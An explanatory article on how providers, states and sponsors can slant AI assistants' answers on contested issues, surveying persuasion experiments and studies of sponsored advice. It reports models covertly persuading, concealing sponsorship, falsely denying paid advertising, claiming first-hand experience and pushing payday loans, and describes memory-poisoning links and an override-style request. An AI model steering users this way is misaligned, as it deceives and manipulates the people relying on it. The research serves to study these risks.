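# Commercial and Political Influence on How AI Assistants Present Contested Issues, and Its Disclosure

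## How outside interests can enter an assistant's answer

AI assistants are conversational products, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them political questions, such as what a ballot measure would change, whether a candidate's claim is true, or who has the better case on immigration. Many of these are contested issues, meaning public questions on which informed people disagree because of values, evidence or both. Readers can see who published each page in a traditional search engine's results, but an assistant gives them a single fluent text in which it is hard to tell one source's contribution from another's.

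Several kinds of party have reasons to influence an assistant's answers. The assistant's provider, the company that builds or runs it, has products to sell and regulators to satisfy. The provider's owner may have political commitments. Governments want foreigners to accept their side of a border dispute. Advertisers, campaigns and donors can act as sponsors, meaning that they give money or another benefit to affect what an assistant says or shows. The opportunity for influence grows as more people ask assistants political questions, and so far the number who do is modest but rising.

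### Political use in 2026

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half of US adults used AI chatbots, about four in ten adults used them to search for information, and 13% used them to get news. *State of the facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026), from a polling centre run jointly by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, put news use at 11%, up from 6% in 2024.

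Fewer people use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said, shortly before the November midterms, that they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Of that 8%, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com. The last group is about 3% of US adults, an estimate based on 427 respondents.

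Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey of 1,000 adults from March 2026, roughly 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so more than four in ten do at least sometimes. Pew asked about one set of elections, while Verasight asked about politics in general. The broader question is probably the better guide for contested issues, since people also argue about rents and immigration in years without an election. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so some of them see AI-written political text without opening an assistant. For Britain, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, cite an estimate by Luettgau and colleagues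 (2025) that around 13% of eligible voters may have used conversational AI to inform their electoral choices.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. The assistant responded that it should not tell him how to vote and offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases might shape the answers.

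### How an answer comes about, and who can reach it

Every assistant is built on a language model, a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. The provider first trains the model on an enormous collection of text, mostly web pages. The model can then continate almost any document but makes a poor assistant, so the provider trains it further, first to imitate examples of good answers and then on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. People choose the better answer, or another model does so by applying a written list of principles.

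The two rounds of training use very different amounts of data. For OLMo 3, a model whose makers publish their data, Ceron and colleagues list 4.05 terabytes of text for the main part of the first round, and 3 gigabytes of example answers and 810 megabytes of preference data for the second. The preference data is one five-thousandth the size of the first-round text. Anyone who controls the later training therefore has far less to rewrite, and small changes may be enough. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that small amounts of ideologically biased example answers can shift a model's positions, even on topics the examples did not cover. But the provider and its contractors control access to this stage.

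Outsiders can influence the first round of training because its text comes from the open web. The best evidence concerns governments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that also appear in news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were pages elsewhere on the web that repeated the wording, so a provider that blocked official domains would still take in most of the material.

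To test whether such text affects a model's answers, they further trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had the same effect, but a weaker one. Llama 2 had originally been trained on little Chinese text, which made it easy to influence, so the size of the effect can't be applied to a large commercial model. They also believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintended. However, models' exposure to state media does not seem to be declining. Solomon Messing, a co-author, reran part of the work on newer models and found that they complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the older ones did.

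When the user types a question, the provider's software combines it with other text into one long input for the model. The system prompt comes before the question and contains standing instructions that the provider or a business customer writes and the user normally does not see. It may set the tone, rule out topics or prescribe how to handle politics. Adding a few sentences to it can change the answers to every user at once. xAI, the provider of Grok, has acknowledged that a change to the software behind Grok's responses steered it toward a particular political topic.

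The assembled text may also contain memory, meaning facts and preferences that the assistant has saved from earlier conversations. Outside companies have tried to add to this memory. Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. The attempts usually relied on a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prepared request to provide a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Free tools generate such buttons. Success varied between assistants and over time. These companies were promoting products and websites, and Microsoft's example of a memory that favours one news outlet is hypothetical.

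Outside interests can also enter through retrieval, the step in which an assistant searches the web or a database and builds its answer from what it finds. Anyone who can get a page into the results can influence the answer, and a trade called generative engine optimisation now publishes or arranges web content so that assistants will cite or repeat it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether state media can influence answers this way. They asked four language models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and let the models draw on state media. When the articles came from one claimant country, the answers shifted toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. When the articles came from all the claimants, answers were more consistent across languages. The models date from 2024,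 and a live search would normally find other sources as well. In some languages, though, state media make up a large share of what is available. Li and colleagues found that they account for 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in a large web collection.

The last layer is the advertising layer, the software that chooses advertisements and displays them around the answer. It handles paid placement, which is content that appears, ranks higher or gets a mention because someone paid. An advertisement below an answer need not affect the model's text, but this separation is a design decision that the provider can change.

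| Stage | Who could intervene | Cost | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Large publishers on the open web, above all states; the provider, by selecting the data | High for a newcomer, little extra for a state that already publishes | Public pages, though usually only the provider knows which ones it used |
| Later training | The provider; contractors who write or rank answers | Some thousands of examples and computing time | Internal files; outsiders see only changed behaviour |
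| System prompt | The provider; a business customer | A few sentences | A text and its edit history, normally out of the user's sight |
| Memory | Anyone who can get a user to click a prepared link | Close to nothing | The link's address; the user's list of saved memories |
| Retrieval | Anyone whose pages rank in a search; the provider, by favouring or excluding sources | Writing and hosting web pages | Public pages, often cited with the answer |
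| Advertising layer | Any advertiser the provider accepts | The price of the advertisement | A label, if the provider shows one; billing records |

The provider can influence an answer at every stage. Its easiest tool is the system prompt, and only the provider holds the record of what that prompt said. Outside sponsors mostly have to work in public, through web pages and links that an investigator can find, but the investigator cannot easily establish whether a particular page changed a particular answer.

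### Framing

None of these interventions requires a false statement, because an answer can also mislead by framing, the choice of which facts, words, causes and options it emphasizes and which it leaves out. The standard account is *Framing* (1993), by the communication scholar Robert Entman. He writes that "Framing essentially involves selection and salience", meaning that a communicator picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable or memorable. A frame can define the problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though not every frame does all four.

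Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One will save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72% of participants. When Kahneman and Tversky instead said that 400 people will die under that option, 22% chose it. Entman warned against assuming that every frame works like this, since readers have their own beliefs. However, experimenters have since shifted people's political opinions with slanted AI assistants.

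A fact-checker who goes through a framed answer sentence by sentence may find no factual errors. Slant, a measurable lean of answers toward one side of a contested issue, can come straight from the training text, so it doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Ceron and colleagues classified samples from the training data of three open models and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances of the models (r = 0.88), in most cases before any later training. Eight issues is a small sample, but the correlation can be explained without a sponsor. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* makes a similar distinction between biases that models inherit from society and restrictions that a state imposes. Steering means deliberately changing an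 assistant's answers to serve an aim the user did not ask for.

The clause about the user's wishes distinguishes steering from open persuasion, in which the audience knows who is speaking and what they want. A campaign leaflet, for example, is openly one-sided. One-sided advice can also be legitimate when the user asks for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude to consult progressive groups and suggest strategic ways to vote. Claude gave her the slanted advice she had asked for, recommending a vote for the incumbent mayor.

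### One question, two true answers

Suppose a user asks what rent control does. One assistant might reply:

> Rent control limits how much a landlord can raise a sitting tenant's rent each year. It protects tenants against sudden increases that could force them out of their homes, even after decades. That helps families plan ahead, keep their children at the same school and stay near work.

Another might reply:

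> Rent control is a legal cap on rent. It limits what owners can earn from letting, and some respond by cutting repairs or selling to owner-occupiers. Each sale leaves fewer rented homes for people still searching. The savings go to existing tenants, including those on high incomes, while newcomers compete for the remaining homes.

An economist on either side of the debate could accept every sentence in both answers. The slant begins with the definition of rent control, which the first answer frames around a tenant facing an increase and the second around a price with a ceiling on it. In the first, the danger comes from the landlord's increase, while in the second it comes from the law and the owners' response to it. The first implies a judgement with "protects" and "force them out", and the second with "including tenants on high incomes". Neither answer recommends a policy, but a reader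 of the first would probably favour keeping rent control and a reader of the second dropping it.

The slant in each answer comes mostly from what it leaves out. The first omits people still looking for a home, and the second omits the tenant who has to leave after decades. Adding "critics say it reduces supply" to the end of the first would do little to correct this. Entman made this point about journalists, who he thought often mistook a scattering of opposing facts for balance, which would require giving two interpretations equal prominence. A user who asks once gets only one of the two answers, with no indication of the other.

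## Experiments in which a slanted assistant moved political opinions

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether differences in slant, like the one between the two answers about rent control, change readers' opinions. They built slanted assistants, had people talk to them and measured opinions afterwards. In most experiments they told the model to change the participant's mind, but in a few they gave it a political slant and let the participant ask for information. Nearly all the evidence comes from paid surveys in which the researchers chose the political topic. In those surveys, a single conversation often moved opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. In the one experiment that followed people through weeks of ordinary use, opinions barely moved.

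### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue one side, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 11.8 points toward its side, GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points and Grok 3 moved them 9.1 points. In the first round of the experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

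Part of the effect comes from the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage over a generic message for either interactive messages or messages customised to the recipient. Hackenburg's British sample was unusually large, so it could reveal a difference that smaller experiments would miss. The two teams nearly agree on customisation, since using information about the participant added only 0.4 points in Britain.

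Other changes mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points to its effect. Two versions of GPT-4o were apparently the same size, but OpenAI had given them different later training, and their effects differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would shift the participant most, and sent only that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

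The easiest change was to reword the prompt. Telling the model to give facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral reframing, or on the personal conversations that some door-to-door campaigners use, shifted opinions less than the basic persuasion prompt. Anyone who writes an assistant's system prompt could add an instruction to give facts and evidence.

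The extra facts were often wrong. An automated check, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims across all models as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts prompt and 78% under the other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the model's claims would then be inaccurate.

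The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not rise. This is a weak test because the share changed so little.

A discontinued experiment on Reddit offers more evidence of the tactics models use when told to persuade. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments, without disclosing that they were AI-written, in a forum where people debate each other's views. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of these comments. About 75% appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% claimed first-hand experience, which a language model does not have. Earlier work had found no claim to authority in most human counter-arguments on the same forum.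 An assistant that presents itself as an AI can't easily claim such experience, but it can cite sources just as often. Jaidka and Ahmed did not measure whether the comments changed anyone's mind.

Opinions of candidates, at least famous ones, are harder to move than opinions of policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of two rival candidates. They ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The table shows how far apart the two groups ended up on a 100-point scale.

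| Vote | Participants | Gap between opposed chatbots | Gap when the chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | 193 without a strong prior view | 22.7 | Not tested |

Because these are gaps between two opposed chatbots, the effect of either one alone is smaller. In the American experiment, the share of participants intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. They also note that about a third of the chatbots' effect on candidate preference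 lasted a month, and that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiments did not test hidden influence.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison with advertising by testing both in the same survey. Among 10,417 Americans, chatbots using two Claude models were no more persuasive than videos of human advocates or campaign advertisements. On immigration, a little over half of the chatbot's effect remained five weeks later.

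Newer models were more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. In the first of its two experiments, four models raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The facts prompt from the British experiment gave no overall advantage. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so whether filling a conversation with information helps seems to depend on the model.

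### Models given only a lean

An assistant can give slanted answers without trying to win an argument. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and told them only that they would work with AI language models. Hidden text attached to each message made GPT-3.5 answer as a liberal or a conservative, while a control group used a neutral version. Participants first asked the model about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About 81% began with a plain "What is" question, much as they would use a search engine.

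On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version moved members of both parties in a conservative direction. Its users had about four times the odds of shifting further in that direction as users of the neutral version. The liberal version had no detectable extra effect on these topics because the neutral version also moved members of both parties to the left. An unmodified model is therefore a poor baseline for measuring slant.

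In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget and asked the model for feedback. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by 5.7% on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5%. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6% and raised education by 5.0%. Participants who recognised the bias shifted as much as those who did not, while those who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. The sample was small, and Fisher and colleagues measured opinions straight after the conversation, on topics where few people hold firm views. They also gave the model instructions for particular topics, which probably made its slant stronger than one learned from training data.

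The earliest such experiments tested writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later attitude survey leaned that way. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues reported a similar shift in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), though Fisher and colleagues describe the evidence on autocomplete as mixed.

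In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave people an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages in divisive political conversations. The conversations improved, but people's policy positions did not change. The shift that Jakesch and colleagues found therefore probably came more from the opinion in the suggested text than from the help with writing.

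In a preliminary test reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or with its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An openly persuasive conversation about a different issue moved participants from the same pool by 0.36. The effect of favourable framing was thus nearly half that of open argument, although the comparison is rough because the topics differed.

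### What happened in ordinary use

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues let participants choose their own topics. They built an assistant with web search and voice functions and randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to different versions of it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The instructions allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.

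After eight weeks, opinions had moved 0.034 standard deviations toward the assistant's side, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, had about ten times the effect. Velez and colleagues also translated the results into votes on an imaginary ballot measure for payments of $1,500 a month. The hidden instructions changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

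One reason is that after five weeks only a third of the people with the slanted version had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's version, and the figure rose to 60%. But even among people who received an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings to bring up basic income received more than twice as many arguments, yet their opinions shifted no more. The passages on basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and they came in the middle of a conversation about something else.

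Some users noticed the slant. On average, people given the slanted assistant rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group rated theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it any less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. Because the effect was so small, Velez and colleagues dropped a planned second survey, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted.

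### Do the survey results carry over?

Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would keep up long, demanding political discussions outside a survey. Their participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average, but they had signed up for a paid task. Real users choose their topics, drop conversations that bore them, and hear from friends, news and rival campaigns. Vargiu and Nai add that people can ignore a source altogether. Voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, and survey experiments guarantee that participants receive it.

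In their 2025 framework, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost campaigns $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods, but that campaigns would struggle to get enough people to talk to the chatbots. An AI provider already has the users, but few of their conversations are about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. They also expect the people who raise politics to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are the hardest to change.

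The usual reply is that even a small effect would matter at scale. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading assistants in March 2025. If one instruction changed the vote of 1% of that many people, it would change 1.2 million votes, enough to decide a close election. Rival advertisements also tend to offset each other, while nothing automatically offsets a slant in a widely used assistant. But this argument can't establish that the effect exists, and the ballot estimate is compatible with anything from a shift of 3.7 points in the intended direction to one of 1.6 points in the opposite direction.

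In the experiment on ordinary use, the assistant had to work a sponsor's subject into conversations about other things. Someone who asks what rent control does has already raised the subject, so the assistant can slant the whole answer. The social-media test and the work of Fisher and colleagues are closer to that case, and both found larger effects. Such questions are also more common than election questions. In the same Anthropic figures, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A provider that slanted all of those answers would reach far more people than one that promoted a single policy but, as Velez and colleagues point out, it would also leave traces across many topics for outside auditors to find.

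## Experiments in which users did not notice sponsored advice

In the eight-week experiment on basic income, people who used the slanted assistant rated it only slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs. Experiments on advertising can test more directly what users notice, because researchers can decide in advance which products count as sponsored and then check whether anyone identifies them. These experiments concern books, flights and loans, and none measured political opinions, so their results can't be used to estimate how a sponsor could affect someone's vote. They show how an assistant can favour one option without saying anything false, and how often users notice.

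### The book experiment

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one title from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software had randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

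Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top and no label. In another, a chatbot displayed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and every book described in the catalogue's words. In the other three versions, the chatbot was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three had a "Sponsored" label on each promoted product and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In another, the chatbot was also told to be so subtle that nobody would notice any bias. Each participant's chatbot ran on one of five models, assigned at random: two Chinese ones, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B, and three American ones, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

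| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral text | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

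Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference in itself, since the gap of 4.4 points between the first two rows could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The chatbot told to conceal its persuasion swayed fewer people, but they still chose sponsored books at twice the rate expected from random choice. The persuading and concealing chatbots differed in degree, since even the plain persuasion prompt included an instruction never to disclose persuasive efforts.

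The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, which is not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not remove the effect. The result also did not depend on one company's model. Under plain persuasion, the share ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but with about 80 people per model, the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

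### How the researchers scored detection

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then ticked the books from their session that the system had seemed to favour. Detection accuracy is the share of ticked books that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero.

A low average can therefore come from people who noticed nothing or from people who guessed wrong. Salvi and colleagues separate the two and find that most of it comes from people who noticed nothing. Under plain persuasion, 78% reported no bias, and 80% of the books ticked by those who did report it were sponsored. On the search page, 12% reported bias but ticked sponsored books at a rate close to chance, so some people evidently report bias without being able to locate it. The share who reported bias with the concealing chatbot, 14.6%, was not statistically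 distinguishable from the 12% on the search page.

The score can be too high or too low. It doesn't count sponsored books that a participant missed, so someone who ticked one of three would still score 100%. It also depends on a question about bias rather than sponsorship, so a participant who read every label but thought the advice was fair would answer no and score zero. The 35.1% in the labelled version therefore probably underestimates how many people knew which books were sponsored.

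The researchers also offered participants $1 to give up their book, to test whether they valued it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people who had merely gone along with the advice should have been more likely to take the money. But about two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar, even though the catalogue's average price was $7.40. Most of them apparently did not care much which book they got, and such people are probably easier to steer than someone choosing a car or a candidate.

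Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. Most people stuck to their decision. The drop was just as large among those who had seen sponsorship labels throughout. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels showed them which products were sponsored but did not make them see the chatbot's descriptions as persuasion.

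### Caveats and flat descriptions

To find out how the chatbots had persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three language models classify every book description and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. Superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of rival books, and links to the reader's own tastes appeared 65 points more often. Demonstrably false praise was rare and appeared only 3 points more often.

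The two tactics most closely associated with a sponsored choice were both ways of describing rival books. One was to add caveats or warnings, such as "it has its moments, but it's not for everyone", an example from the researchers' coding guide. These were 55 points more common for rivals than for sponsored books. The other was to describe a rival so flatly that the text read like a genre label, as in "A collection of cosmic horror short stories". Such flat descriptions were 42 points more common for rivals. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

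In the statistical model, moving from even-handed to completely one-sided use of caveats was associated with a 21-point rise in the chance that a reader chose a sponsored option. The same shift was associated with a rise of 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 points for links to the reader's tastes. These are only associations, because the chatbots chose their tactics as each conversation developed. An undecided reader, for example, might have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade. The effect of praise is also hard to estimate, because almost every conversation included it.

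When the prompt required concealment, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, while the gap in caveats mostly remained, at 38 points. A caveat about a rival looks candid, which may be why caveats persisted when the chatbot had to hide its aim.

### The same neglect in an answer about rents

The book experiment gives a more precise idea of what slant by omission might look like on a contested issue. Suppose a user mentions that her daughter can't find a flat and asks what the city could do about high rents. An assistant with a sponsor in the building industry might reply:

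> The most promising step is to let builders put up more homes. New flats draw better-off tenants out of older buildings, which frees their old homes for others. That would help people like your daughter, who need a first place near work. Rent control limits annual increases, though results have varied and it can be hard to enforce. Housing vouchers are payments toward rent.

This invented answer names three policies, so it looks like a survey of the options. It spends 43 words on building, explaining how it would work and linking it to the user's family. Rent control gets 16 words, most of them caveats, and vouchers get a six-word definition. The caveats about rent control are fair, but building has drawbacks too. It takes years, and the new flats may be too expensive for the daughter. Still, an honest assistant may also spend more words on the policy it has better evidence for.

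It is unknown whether the tactics would work as well on contested political issues. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, ask whether an assistant might bias a political answer according to which party had paid the company, but they give no evidence that this has happened. Someone comparing unfamiliar novels has little else to judge the chatbot's advice by, while many people already have a view on rent control and will hear other arguments about it. The political experiments suggest that such views move much less than the 61% figure would imply, although in one of them, recognising the bias did not protect participants from it.

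### Advertisements inside the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested advertisements in ordinary chatbot use, where people have less reason to expect them than when shopping. In the study, 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter. The software inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic and prompted the model to mention it subtly in the reply. One group saw no advertisements, another saw hidden ones, and a third saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained them. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half the older GPT-3.5.

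In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertisements. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references and thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources. Participants rated GPT-4o with hidden advertisements as more credible and helpful than GPT-4o without any, but with about 30 people in each group, this difference is only suggestive. *Ads That Talk Back*, the published version of the study by Tang, Sun and colleagues, reports that people in the group using GPT-4o with hidden advertisements received the products 19.1% more positively than those in any other group. GPT-3.5 was clumsier, and one participant compared it to a salesperson.

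About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Far more typed a question or complaint into the chat, such as asking why the chatbot was promoting something or telling it to take out the part about Nike. One participant reported asking the chatbot whether someone was paying it to advertise and being told no. Tang and colleagues conclude that chatbots should offer advertising controls and explanations within the conversation, where users look for them. That would help only if the replies are truthful, and whoever writes the system prompt can influence those replies too.

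### What happens when the user asks for a table

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models without human participants. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. When a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, the model could suggest a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

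In another test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and on average the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 95% of the replies that mentioned it, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, and here too the bias came from emphasis and omission.

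Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. To see what a customer could do about the problem, they added one of four short requests to the customer's message, each no longer than about thirty tokens (the word fragments that models process). The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

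| Request added to the message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

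The table request nearly eliminated the sponsored recommendations. The highest remaining rate was 8%, for a small IBM model. For GPT-4o, the request lowered the rate from 45% to zero, while an operator's instruction in the system prompt to serve only the customer lowered it to 26%. The starting rates are less certain because they depend on which model judges the replies. The average for the open models was 71% under one judge's ratings, rather than 47%. After the table request, the average was below 2% under all three judges' ratings.

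The title claims more for the table than the experiment can support. The winning request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone removed most of the effect. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the rule, so the table's own contribution is unknown. The model also had a complete list of only two flights to put in the table.

Harmful products are the exception. When a simulated user in financial distress asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, the two OpenAI models mentioned a lender or such a loan in all 200 trials. The ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Wu and colleagues had found that every model they tested on this recommended the loans at least 60% of the time, except Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never did. Maier and colleagues did not test their requests in this case.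 They argue that someone in such distress is in no position to compare offers, and that only the model's safety training can help.

A user with a political question could make a similar request, such as for a table of policies with the main arguments for and against each. In the rent example, this would make it harder for the assistant to explain how one policy works while only defining another. But the table would have no price column to settle the choice, and the assistant would still decide which policies to list and how to word each argument. None of these experiments tested such a request.

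### Why slant is harder to see in a conversation

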